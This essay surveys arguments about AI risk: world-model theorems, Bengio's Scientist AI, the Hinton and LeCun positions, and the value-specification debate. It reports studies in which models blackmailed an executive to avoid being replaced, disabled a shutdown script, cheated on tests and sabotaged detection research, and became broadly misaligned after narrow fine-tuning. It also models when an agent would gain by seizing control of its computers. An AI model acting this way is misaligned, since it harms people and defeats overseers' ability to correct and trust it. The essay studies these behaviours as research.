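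Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a system to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would win more often if it killed everyone. But they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two realisations but not the third.

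Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, offers a reason for drawing it there. The system is perfectly able to consider changing its goal, but it needs a standard for deciding whether to, and its only standard is the goal it already has. In the notation above, replacing U with some other score V is one more action, so the agent compares

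U(T(s, keep U)) with U(T(s, switch to V))

An agent that cares only about winning at Go will predict fewer wins if it stops caring about Go, so it keeps that goal. An accurate world model strengthens its resistance to changing goals, because it lets the agent foresee the consequences of a change.

Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI orders a paperclip-maximising system to adopt a different goal, threatening to destroy every paperclip it finds if the system refuses and promising to maintain a mountain of them if it agrees. The system would then give up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that a superintelligent system might discover and act on.

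His reply works for an agent with one fixed final goal. He admits that people may not have final goals, and the same may be true of trained neural networks. A system with many competing tendencies could revise its aims as people do, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon have given a good reason to doubt that future systems will fit the formula, but a system that doesn't fit it isn't necessarily safe. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

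### Competent agents need world models

The formula treats T as a separate part, but many agents have no such part. Developers train them by trial and error until they act well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991 that intelligent behaviour might need no internal model, since an agent can always consult the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain assumptions an agent with broad, long-term competence must have an internal model.

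They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. People can give it goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

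|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimated probability could be off by as much as 0.75 if the agent can handle only two subgoals, which makes the estimate worthless. The maximum error falls to 0.11 with 51 subgoals and to 0.05 with 201.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on some fraction of pushes. The robot's goal is either to turn left and then see the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or to turn right and then see it open more than six times. A competent robot chooses the option that is more likely to succeed. If it turns right when the threshold is six but left when the threshold is seven, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. An observer can work this out from the robot's first turn at each threshold, without looking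 inside the robot.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. He also showed that testing an agent on goals with two alternatives is enough. He points out that even an agent that can see nothing could satisfy the theorem by making the right first move and then wandering at random, without ever finding out whether it had succeeded. It needs the right probabilities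 only because its goals refer to the hidden state of the world. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world.

The theorem has limits that matter for arguments about risk. If an event has a probability of 1%, the agent with 51 subgoals could be wrong by two percentage points, twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore be very competent and still have a poor model of rare disasters. Richens and colleagues proved separately that agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model at all. They also say the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

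The theorem shows that competence implies a world model. The Othello example is a counterexample to the converse, because the same T fits an agent that tries to win, an agent that tries to lose and a predictor that tries to do neither. According to Richens and colleagues, a world model and a goal determine what an agent should do, an agent's behaviour and a world model help to identify its goal, and its behaviour and goal reveal a world model. Each inference needs two of the three, so someone who has found only a world model can infer neither the goal nor the behaviour.

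The agents in the theorem also pursue whatever goal they are given and have none of their own. An agent could meet all of the theorem's assumptions and still lack the lasting objectives that Carlsmith's argument requires.

### Leaving the goals out on purpose

If a world model can exist without goals, perhaps developers should build one that way. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants to do this. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system needs three things to threaten human control: intelligence, a range of possible actions, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have the intelligence but no preferences about what happens, and it could act only by answering questions.

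The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the available data and weights each theory by

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

A theory gets more weight the better it predicts the data, and half as much for every extra bit needed to write it down. The other part, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. When several theories explain the data equally well, the estimate should reflect all of them.

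Bengio and colleagues use a classifier to illustrate what they mean by a preference. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one that gives double weight to a particular class does. By this standard, Othello-GPT has no preference between C3 and C4. The Scientist AI would likewise be trained towards a single correct probability for each question, so it would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. Even an honest forecast can affect events, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as though it did not exist or could not influence events.

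Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help scientists and to check the actions of AI agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. In the short term, they plan to make this guardrail by further training an existing model. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the approach.

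Bengio and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the plan. A user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, but say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. A second weakness is that real networks would only approximate the correct probabilities.

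Other researchers want to use world models to build agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in agents that learn how the world works and use this knowledge to decide what to do. A safe predictor could therefore become a component of someone else's agent.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

This possibility is the best reason to connect world models with danger. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good actions for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the world. Learning T is most of the work of building such an agent, since it may take most of the text on the internet, while a person can write down U in one sentence.

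The simplest way to add a goal is to put it in the prompt. Imagine a network like Othello-GPT, trained on random games that each carry a label for the winner. If we tell it that Black won the present game, then by Bayes' rule its prediction for Black's next move should be

P(a | s, Black wins) = P(Black wins | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(Black wins | s)

Suppose for simplicity that only C3 and C4 are available, and that Black wins 60% of random games after C3 and 40% after C4. Without the label, the network gives each move a probability of 50%. With the label, it gives C3 a probability of 60%. Nobody rewarded the network for winning, and its training games were random, but anyone who follows its predictions will now win more often.

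A language model can take a much richer label, such as a description of a skilled hacker who wants to break into a bank. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained only to predict human text has no goals. But if the prompt describes a person's goals, the output is a sample of what someone with those goals would plausibly have written, so the character's U guides the text.

Reinforcement learning can build a goal into a system more permanently. A program lets the system act, scores the results, and adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. If researchers had Othello-GPT play complete games and rewarded it for winning, it would not have to learn from scratch how to track the board. Developers already use reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

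Training may give the system a goal its developers did not want. They may have rewarded the wrong thing, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. Even if the reward is right, the system may learn a different goal that earns the same reward in training, which they call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an Othello network trained only against beginners might learn to take as many discs as possible, because this is enough to beat them, and keep doing it against experts who exploit it.

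Tools give a model its range of actions. A short program can send the model a goal and a record of events, run whatever command the model writes, add the result to the record and repeat. The model needs no lasting memory of its goal, because the program sends the goal every time. In 2023 David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, told the New Statesman that people don't give these systems the agency they would need to carry out the threats that worry Hinton. Bengio and colleagues observe that by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on systems that plan and act on their own.

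A good predictor can still be a poor planner. If each step of a prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-step predictions will be right throughout. An agent can reduce the damage by checking the result of each step, unless an early mistake is irreversible. A model that imitates people with goals may also imitate their limitations. These are reasons to expect a delay between a good world model and a good agent, but not to think the gap is hard to close.

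### Signs of goals in language models

Language models seem to do some steering even in ordinary writing. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended in "grab it", and before starting the second line the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word influenced the words before it, which fits the definition of a goal as an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. But this goal lasted for only one line, and a system can plan a rhyme without having any further goal.

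Anthropic's experiments on blackmail, also from 2025, involved longer chains of action. A model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Models from other companies often did the same. The experiments show that a language model can use what it has read about a person to pursue an end that the person opposes. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options.

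It is unclear how far these goals are the model's own. It may have been continuing a story in which a threatened machine fights back, and a different prompt would then have produced a different character. The distinction matters for prediction because a goal that comes from the prompt should disappear when the prompt is removed, while one that comes from training may appear in any context. It matters less to the people threatened, who can be harmed either way. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, there was little doubt that systems built from language models could pursue an outcome over many steps.

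### Hinton's premise about control

In an interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton argues that a useful agent must be able to set itself subgoals. For example, someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Much like Carlsmith, he then reasons that agents will seek power and resist being turned off, because both help with nearly any goal. He says agents would work out the need for self-preservation for themselves rather than have it as an instinct.

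The interviewer raised LeCun's view with Hinton that people would have to design bad intentions into such systems. If Hinton's argument is sound, they would not have to, because the search for power comes from T and a harmless U. Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at about 20%, but called such numbers "gut feelings".

The New Statesman reports that the investor Marc Andreessen rejects the premise because AI "doesn't have goals" and isn't alive. This objection is weak because AlphaZero isn't alive either, and it selects moves in order to win. Hinton conceded to the magazine that nobody knows what motives existing systems have, if any, but his argument requires only a system that selects actions for their results.

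Müller and Cannon raise a better objection. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but has never tried to secure its electricity supply. Making it better at Go would not change this, because its model covers only the board. Hinton's premise therefore requires a model as broad as the one Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires, which includes the system's own off switch. A finding about world models could change the argument on this point. However, the objection offers little reassurance about language models, because their training text includes a lot about computers, companies and people turning machines off.

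Evidence from shutdown tests is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In some runs the model disabled the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model stopped interfering. A deep-seated drive to survive would probably not have disappeared so easily. But the original result fits quite well with Hinton's claim that systems will resist shutdown for the sake of their tasks.

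He also says that power is helpful "other things being equal", and often they are not. Suppose an agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing, and has a 95% chance of completing it in the ordinary way. It could first try to take control of the computers it runs on. This works with probability q, and the agent then has a 99% chance of completing the task. If the attempt fails, people turn the agent off and it scores 0. The expected score is 0.95 for the ordinary way and 0.99q for trying to take control, so the attempt is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.96. A weak agent will therefore do as people ask even though a much stronger one with the same goal will not, which makes the weak agent's good behaviour poor evidence of how strong agents will behave.

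The result changes if U includes a penalty for taking control without permission. With a penalty of 0.1, taking control scores at most 0.89, so the ordinary way is better however capable the agent becomes. But if the ordinary way had only a 50% chance of success, that penalty would be too small, and a sufficiently capable agent would still do better by taking control. Hinton's premise is therefore plausible for capable agents that place little or no value on human control, but it doesn't follow from having goals alone. Developers could rely on a penalty only if they knew that training had put it into the agent's actual goals, and a misspecified or misgeneralised goal could leave it out.

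## Values: knowing what people want and acting on it

People would want a powerful agent to avoid many things besides taking control without permission. People who worried about AI used to doubt that anyone could list them all. Language models now seem to have learned many of them from text, which gives people who accept the world-model findings a reason to be less alarmed. A system that accurately represents what people want should not cause a disaster by misreading an instruction.

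### Wishes and literal-minded machines

Yudkowsky illustrated the old worry in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump. It resets time over and over until events score highly on a function that its user has defined. A fire has trapped the user's mother in a building, and he defines the score as her distance from the centre of it. Suppose three futures are possible:

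| Future | Distance in metres | Distance, plus 1,000 if she lives | A sensible person's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters carry her out unharmed. | 30 | 1,030 | 10 |
| She escapes by a longer route with terrible burns. | 60 | 1,060 | 4 |
| An explosion kills her and throws her body clear. | 150 | 150 | 0 |

With the first score, the machine picks the explosion. Adding 1,000 points for her survival rules that out, but the machine then picks the burns because she ends up farther away. Yudkowsky also gives the machine an Emergency Regret Button, with a huge penalty for any future in which the user presses it. A flaming beam then crushes the user before he can reach the button, so the penalty doesn't apply.

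Only the ratings in the last column identify the right future, and nobody could write down everything a sensible person considers when giving such a rating. Nate Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instruction left out everything else he cared about. Soares and Yudkowsky both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied AI risk long before language models became useful.

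### Barnett's case for updating

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look easier than MIRI had portrayed it. The model usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. It also generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

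Barnett distinguishes knowing what people value from what MIRI called value identification, which means having an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. A system that knows what people value might still lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, so a programmer could in principle use a model like it as the function. An agent's utility function U(s) would then be the rating that a future model gives to a description or picture of the state s.

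He claimed that MIRI had described two hard problems, specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later he restated the point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many people expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend.

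Barnett drew on everyday experience with GPT-4 and reported no measured test. The lack of a test hardly matters for ordinary requests, because the experience is so familiar. It matters more if a model's ratings are used as U, because a rating that is nearly always right can still fail when an agent searches for the option with the highest rating.

Suppose one plan in a million is terrible, but the model wrongly gives it the top score. A person who asks about a few hundred plans will probably never see the mistake. An agent that considers ten million plans will find about ten such plans, and the chance that it finds none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If good plans rarely get the top score, the agent will very likely choose a terrible one. MIRI's researchers discussed a related problem called edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring option is an extreme case that nobody had in mind.

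Barnett thinks human-level moral judgement is a reasonable standard, and he takes Yudkowsky's story about the fire to require nothing more, which is a fair reading. But a human judge would also make mistakes that a sufficiently thorough search could find, so meeting this standard wouldn't make U safe for a very powerful agent to maximise.

### A genie that knows but doesn't care

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting it to prefer those things. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something large and intricate into the system's preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which are useful parts but don't solve the main problem.

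Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, defended this distinction in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that an AI could understand an instruction perfectly and have no reason to follow it. He was answering people who thought that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to do much harm, and that a clever one would understand and obey.

Bensinger imagined programmers writing the goals of a simple "seed" AI, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. By then it understands their wishes better than they do, but its goals still come from code they wrote when they understood much less. They can't ask the finished system how to write the seed. They could tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough, but they would have to define "friendly" in code, and any mistake in the definition would shape what the system became.

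*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose goal is to make humans happy, and which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. People protest, and the AI understands that its programmers now regret the goal. It carries on because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they wanted, much as Häggström's Go-playing agent has no reason to give up Go.

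Similarly, people can understand how evolution shaped them without adopting its "purpose". MIRI's technical agenda pointed out that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet people who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Barnett's critics also had to explain why preferences should be harder to train than knowledge. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics too, so many kinds of training will expose the fault. But a system can excel at astrophysics without caring about people, so training it in astrophysics may not expose that it doesn't care.

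A critic writing as 1a3orn objected that developers can make training correct bad preferences as well, by including thousands of examples in which the system has to behave decently. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamonds will help, perhaps because its developers will otherwise change it. It behaves as they hope, so training has no bad behaviour to correct. 1a3orn was not convinced, and argued that feedback becomes more detailed as a system improves. For example, a system that learns never to lie can later learn exceptions, such as lying to Nazis.

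Bensinger's example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove that a system has the right goal, but it doesn't show that training usually produces systems with the wrong one. That would require an argument that rewarding decent behaviour is likely to produce the goal of calculating pi or some other unwanted goal.

### What MIRI had predicted

Much of the thread was about whether Barnett had described MIRI's earlier views correctly. MIRI's defenders have good evidence, including the title of Bensinger's essay, that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Barnett agreed and said so at the top of his post, but some readers still thought he was claiming the opposite.

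Barnett has good evidence that MIRI also considered value identification hard. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". He also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his 2017 talk, he said that most of the critical work was in designing a way for machines to learn values and connecting the result correctly to the part that chooses actions.

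In the same thread, a commenter called gallabytes accused Yudkowsky of having expected that AI systems would not understand human concepts until shortly before they became superintelligent, or later. Barnett cited a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky approved of the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Another reader pointed out that the original exchange was about how fast AI would progress and had nothing to do with alignment. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability like GPT-4's so early, but he denied that it solved a major part of the problem.

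Both sides are right about part of the record. GPT-4 doesn't refute the argument that a system can know what people want without caring about it, because MIRI's researchers expected such knowledge all along. But they were wrong about when it would arrive, which affects the argument about the seed. The programmers in Bensinger's argument had to define the goals of a system that didn't yet understand them, whereas developers of language models first train a network on a huge amount of human writing and then train it to behave as they want.

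Bensinger asked how, concretely, this helps. He saw little progress in a line of code that asks GPT-4 what is good, since a program could equally well phone a random person and ask. One commenter replied that the person would be slower and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. gallabytes suggested making AI systems reason in written English, so that people can read their plans. Both proposals give developers new tools, but the first still requires the system to act on the advice it gets, and the second requires it to write down its real reasons.

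### Human values as a target for training

John Wentworth works out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) how a network's existing knowledge of human values might make training easier. He considers a network that first learns to predict, as a language model does, and then learns from feedback about what people want.

A model can predict people accurately without making their values easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values, but nobody would know where to look for them. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks often represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction.

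Wentworth's explanation is that a tree is a "natural abstraction". The exact positions of its molecules make no predictable difference to anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep a summary. He expects human values to work roughly the same way, and gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will represent them simply.

The second stage is harder because feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Raters make mistakes and reward answers that merely look good. Wentworth hopes that a network that already represents human values will use that representation to predict the feedback. For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to lead the network to that representation, but too noisy for it to learn how the raters actually behave. He admits that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions.

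Weighting goals by 2^(−length), as Bengio and colleagues do for theories, illustrates the difficulty. Let H be the goal of doing what people want, and R the goal of doing whatever raters will approve. Suppose that, given the network's world model, H takes 20 bits to specify and R takes 22. H then starts out 2², or 4, times as likely as R.

Suppose H and R recommend different answers in one example, and the raters choose R's. If each goal predicts the raters' choice 90% of the time, this example multiplies the odds on R by 0.9/0.1 = 9, making them 9 to 4 in R's favour. If the feedback is noisier and each goal predicts the choice only 60% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, and it takes four such examples to put R ahead. Noise therefore slows the shift towards R, but enough examples of the raters' mistakes will still put R ahead.

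A better world model doesn't change this, as one of Barnett's commenters observed, because it makes unwanted goals easier to specify too. If H and R would have taken 1,000 and 1,002 bits to specify without a world model, the world model saves 980 bits on each and leaves the odds at 4 to 1. The saving still helps, because developers need much less feedback to distinguish either goal from everything else a system might do. Stephen McAleese pointed out in the same thread that developers already benefit from this. The reward model that scores a language model's answers during training typically starts as a copy of a language model, so it can use what that model has learned about people.

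Even if the network represents human values simply, Wentworth gives only a 10–20% chance that feedback will make it act on them. Multiplying by his 70% chance that it represents them simply gives 7–14%, and he puts the chance of the whole route working at about 10%. He most expects it to fail through deception, which need not be intentional, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to work will select for that appearance. If the route did succeed, nobody would know for sure, but he thinks the outcome would be close to the best possible, because the AI could help design its successors without passing on errors in its values.

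A system might also be safe enough without a faithful copy of human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AI systems with alien motivations might be reliable enough for real use, even in situations their training didn't cover. Its author is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

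### When models know better and do it anyway

Vojta Kovarik took a middle position in the debate on Barnett's post. He thinks that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful models keep caring in new situations, under much greater pressure to achieve results, and when other aims compete. He said he would become more optimistic if developers, without relying on separate filters, could make models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules.

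Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail experiment, tested how models act when other aims compete with what people want. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal. In some versions the fictional firm planned to replace the model, and in others the firm's plans conflicted with the goal. Blackmail rates were 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

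Ignorance of human values doesn't explain these results. Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was risky and unethical, then recommended it as possibly the most effective option in the time available. Other models also acknowledged the ethical problem before going ahead. Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what caused an action, but it shows that the model had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers added an instruction not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail became less common but did not stop.

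Critics say such scenarios are too artificial to reveal much. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. The blackmail study did include controls, and when the researchers removed the conflict over goals and made blackmail useless, the models almost never tried it.

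A model might also have treated the scenario as fiction. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of those where it said it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if the model blackmailed people only because it recognised a story, but its statements may not have reflected what drove its behaviour.

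Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail in this test. So further training can change what a model does with its knowledge, at least in a well-known scenario. But newer models are also better at recognising tests, and good behaviour in a test they recognise is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Any current chatbot can explain why breaking into a company's computers is wrong, yet in July 2026 agents hacked Hugging Face, a real company, while they were being tested.

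### Narrow training, broad changes

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily training can change which values a model acts on. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included the claim that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The misaligned model's rate was lower, about 6%, on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

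In a control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code but explained that they needed it for a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same in both experiments, the misalignment depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. In the first experiment, they implied that it betrayed people who trusted it. A model needs a fairly good grasp of human intentions to respond to that difference.

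Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns of activity in GPT-4o that were associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. These results support Wentworth's idea that training can use a representation the network already has. They also support the objection to it, because a model learns what villains are like as well as what decent people are like, and a small amount of training can move it towards either.

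No sensible developer would deliberately train an assistant to betray its users, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. A November 2025 study by Anthropic was closer to ordinary practice. A model learned to cheat on programming tests in environments Anthropic had used for real training, and then began to misbehave more widely. In 12% of runs, it tried to sabotage research intended to detect such cheating. This setup was partly artificial too, because the researchers had first given the model documents explaining how to cheat. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

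### The same knowledge used against people

Blackmail requires an accurate model of what someone values. A threat to reveal an affair works only on someone who badly wants it kept secret. If the AI's goals included the executive's welfare, the same knowledge would be a reason to leave him alone. Louis Rosenberg has similarly distinguished knowing humans from being human.

Deception depends on the same knowledge. To satisfy its raters without doing what they want, a system has to predict what will look good to them, which it does better the more it knows about people. A better understanding of human values therefore makes a well-intentioned system more helpful, but it also makes a badly trained one harder to catch.

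Telling a machine what people want has become easier. If someone words a request to get their mother out of a burning building badly, a system that is trying to help is now unlikely to throw her out of it. Developers can also consult the system's judgement while it is still too weak to take control. But they still have to make it act on that judgement when another goal competes, and they can't rely only on how well it behaves when it knows people are watching.

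## The argument from missing world models to safety

Some people doubt that AI systems know anything, so they don't worry that these systems will use knowledge against them. The September 2026 TechCentral.ie column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* accepts that people might use AI to design weapons of mass destruction. But it argues that a language model can't decide to wipe out humanity, because it can't reason and has no mind, memory or model of the world. Yann LeCun defends a more careful version of this argument.

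### LeCun's argument

LeCun's statements between 2023 and 2026 fit together like this:

1. Language models lack world models, can't plan and have no lasting memory.
2. A system that lacks these things can't reach human-level intelligence.
3. Only a system at or above human level could threaten humanity.
4. So language models don't threaten humanity.

The numbering is a reconstruction, but he has made every point in some form. According to TechSpot, he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that they aren't as smart as a house cat. In July 2026 he blamed their reliance on text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that even the biggest chatbot, trained on all the text online, learns less about the world than a child does by looking around. In September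 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) also reports his view that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns of.

This conclusion applies only to language models, and LeCun expects other kinds of AI to go further. At Sciences Po he said that machines more intelligent than people will probably appear, though not in the next three years. In April, according to Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. So even if every premise is true, the argument is reassuring only for some years.

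LeCun is also trying to build those machines. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) describes plans to use the company's systems in factories, robotics and health care. The systems are meant to learn from reality and choose actions by predicting what will happen next. LeCun hopes they will plan, reason and anticipate the results of their own actions, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Language models are said to be harmless because they lack these abilities. Alliancy's reporter ended by remarking that LeCun's world models seem to be the ones to worry about.

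His long-term calm therefore rests on a separate claim, that people will be able to control such systems. He was already making it in June 2023, when he told the BBC that AI would surpass human intelligence in years if not decades but wouldn't escape human control. Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, quotes him saying that even a highly advanced system would "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that people who realise a system isn't safe won't build it. Neither reason depends on missing world models. Their absence only postpones the problem if people can't control superhuman machines, and if people can, it hardly matters to the risk of a takeover whether language models could become such machines.

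### What language models can already predict

LeCun uses "world model" to mean something that predicts the results of actions, so the Othello and "spider" experiments don't refute his first premise. Testing that premise requires checking whether an agent built from a language model can predict the results of its actions.

How well an agent trained on text can predict the results of its actions probably depends on where it acts. LeCun's examples are mostly physical, and text is a poor way to learn what happens when someone tilts a full cup. An agent working on a computer is better placed because its actions are commands, the results come back as text, and its training data contain a huge number of both.

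The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns world models of this kind, but nobody has shown that any language model meets its assumptions. Still, the longer the tasks an agent can finish, the more likely it seems that something in it predicts the effects of its commands.

LeCun himself has narrowed the premise. In 2024 he denied that language models could reason. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. This is a large exception for an argument about safety, because hackers use software to attack software.

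His argument about memory is stronger. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so the network itself retains nothing from one session to the next. But a program can save the model's notes and add them to its input later, much as someone with amnesia might use a diary.

### Games, mathematics and driving

ARC-AGI-3 is one test of the second premise. It is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. This is close to a test for a world model in LeCun's sense. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting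 a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text available to it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

This result is awkward for LeCun either way. If Astra learned to predict what its moves would do in an unfamiliar game, a system built on a language model can acquire a world model in his sense, at least of a small world. If it didn't, a system can do well on such a test without a world model. The gap between the two scores also suggests that surrounding software can supply some of the memory the network lacks.

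Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

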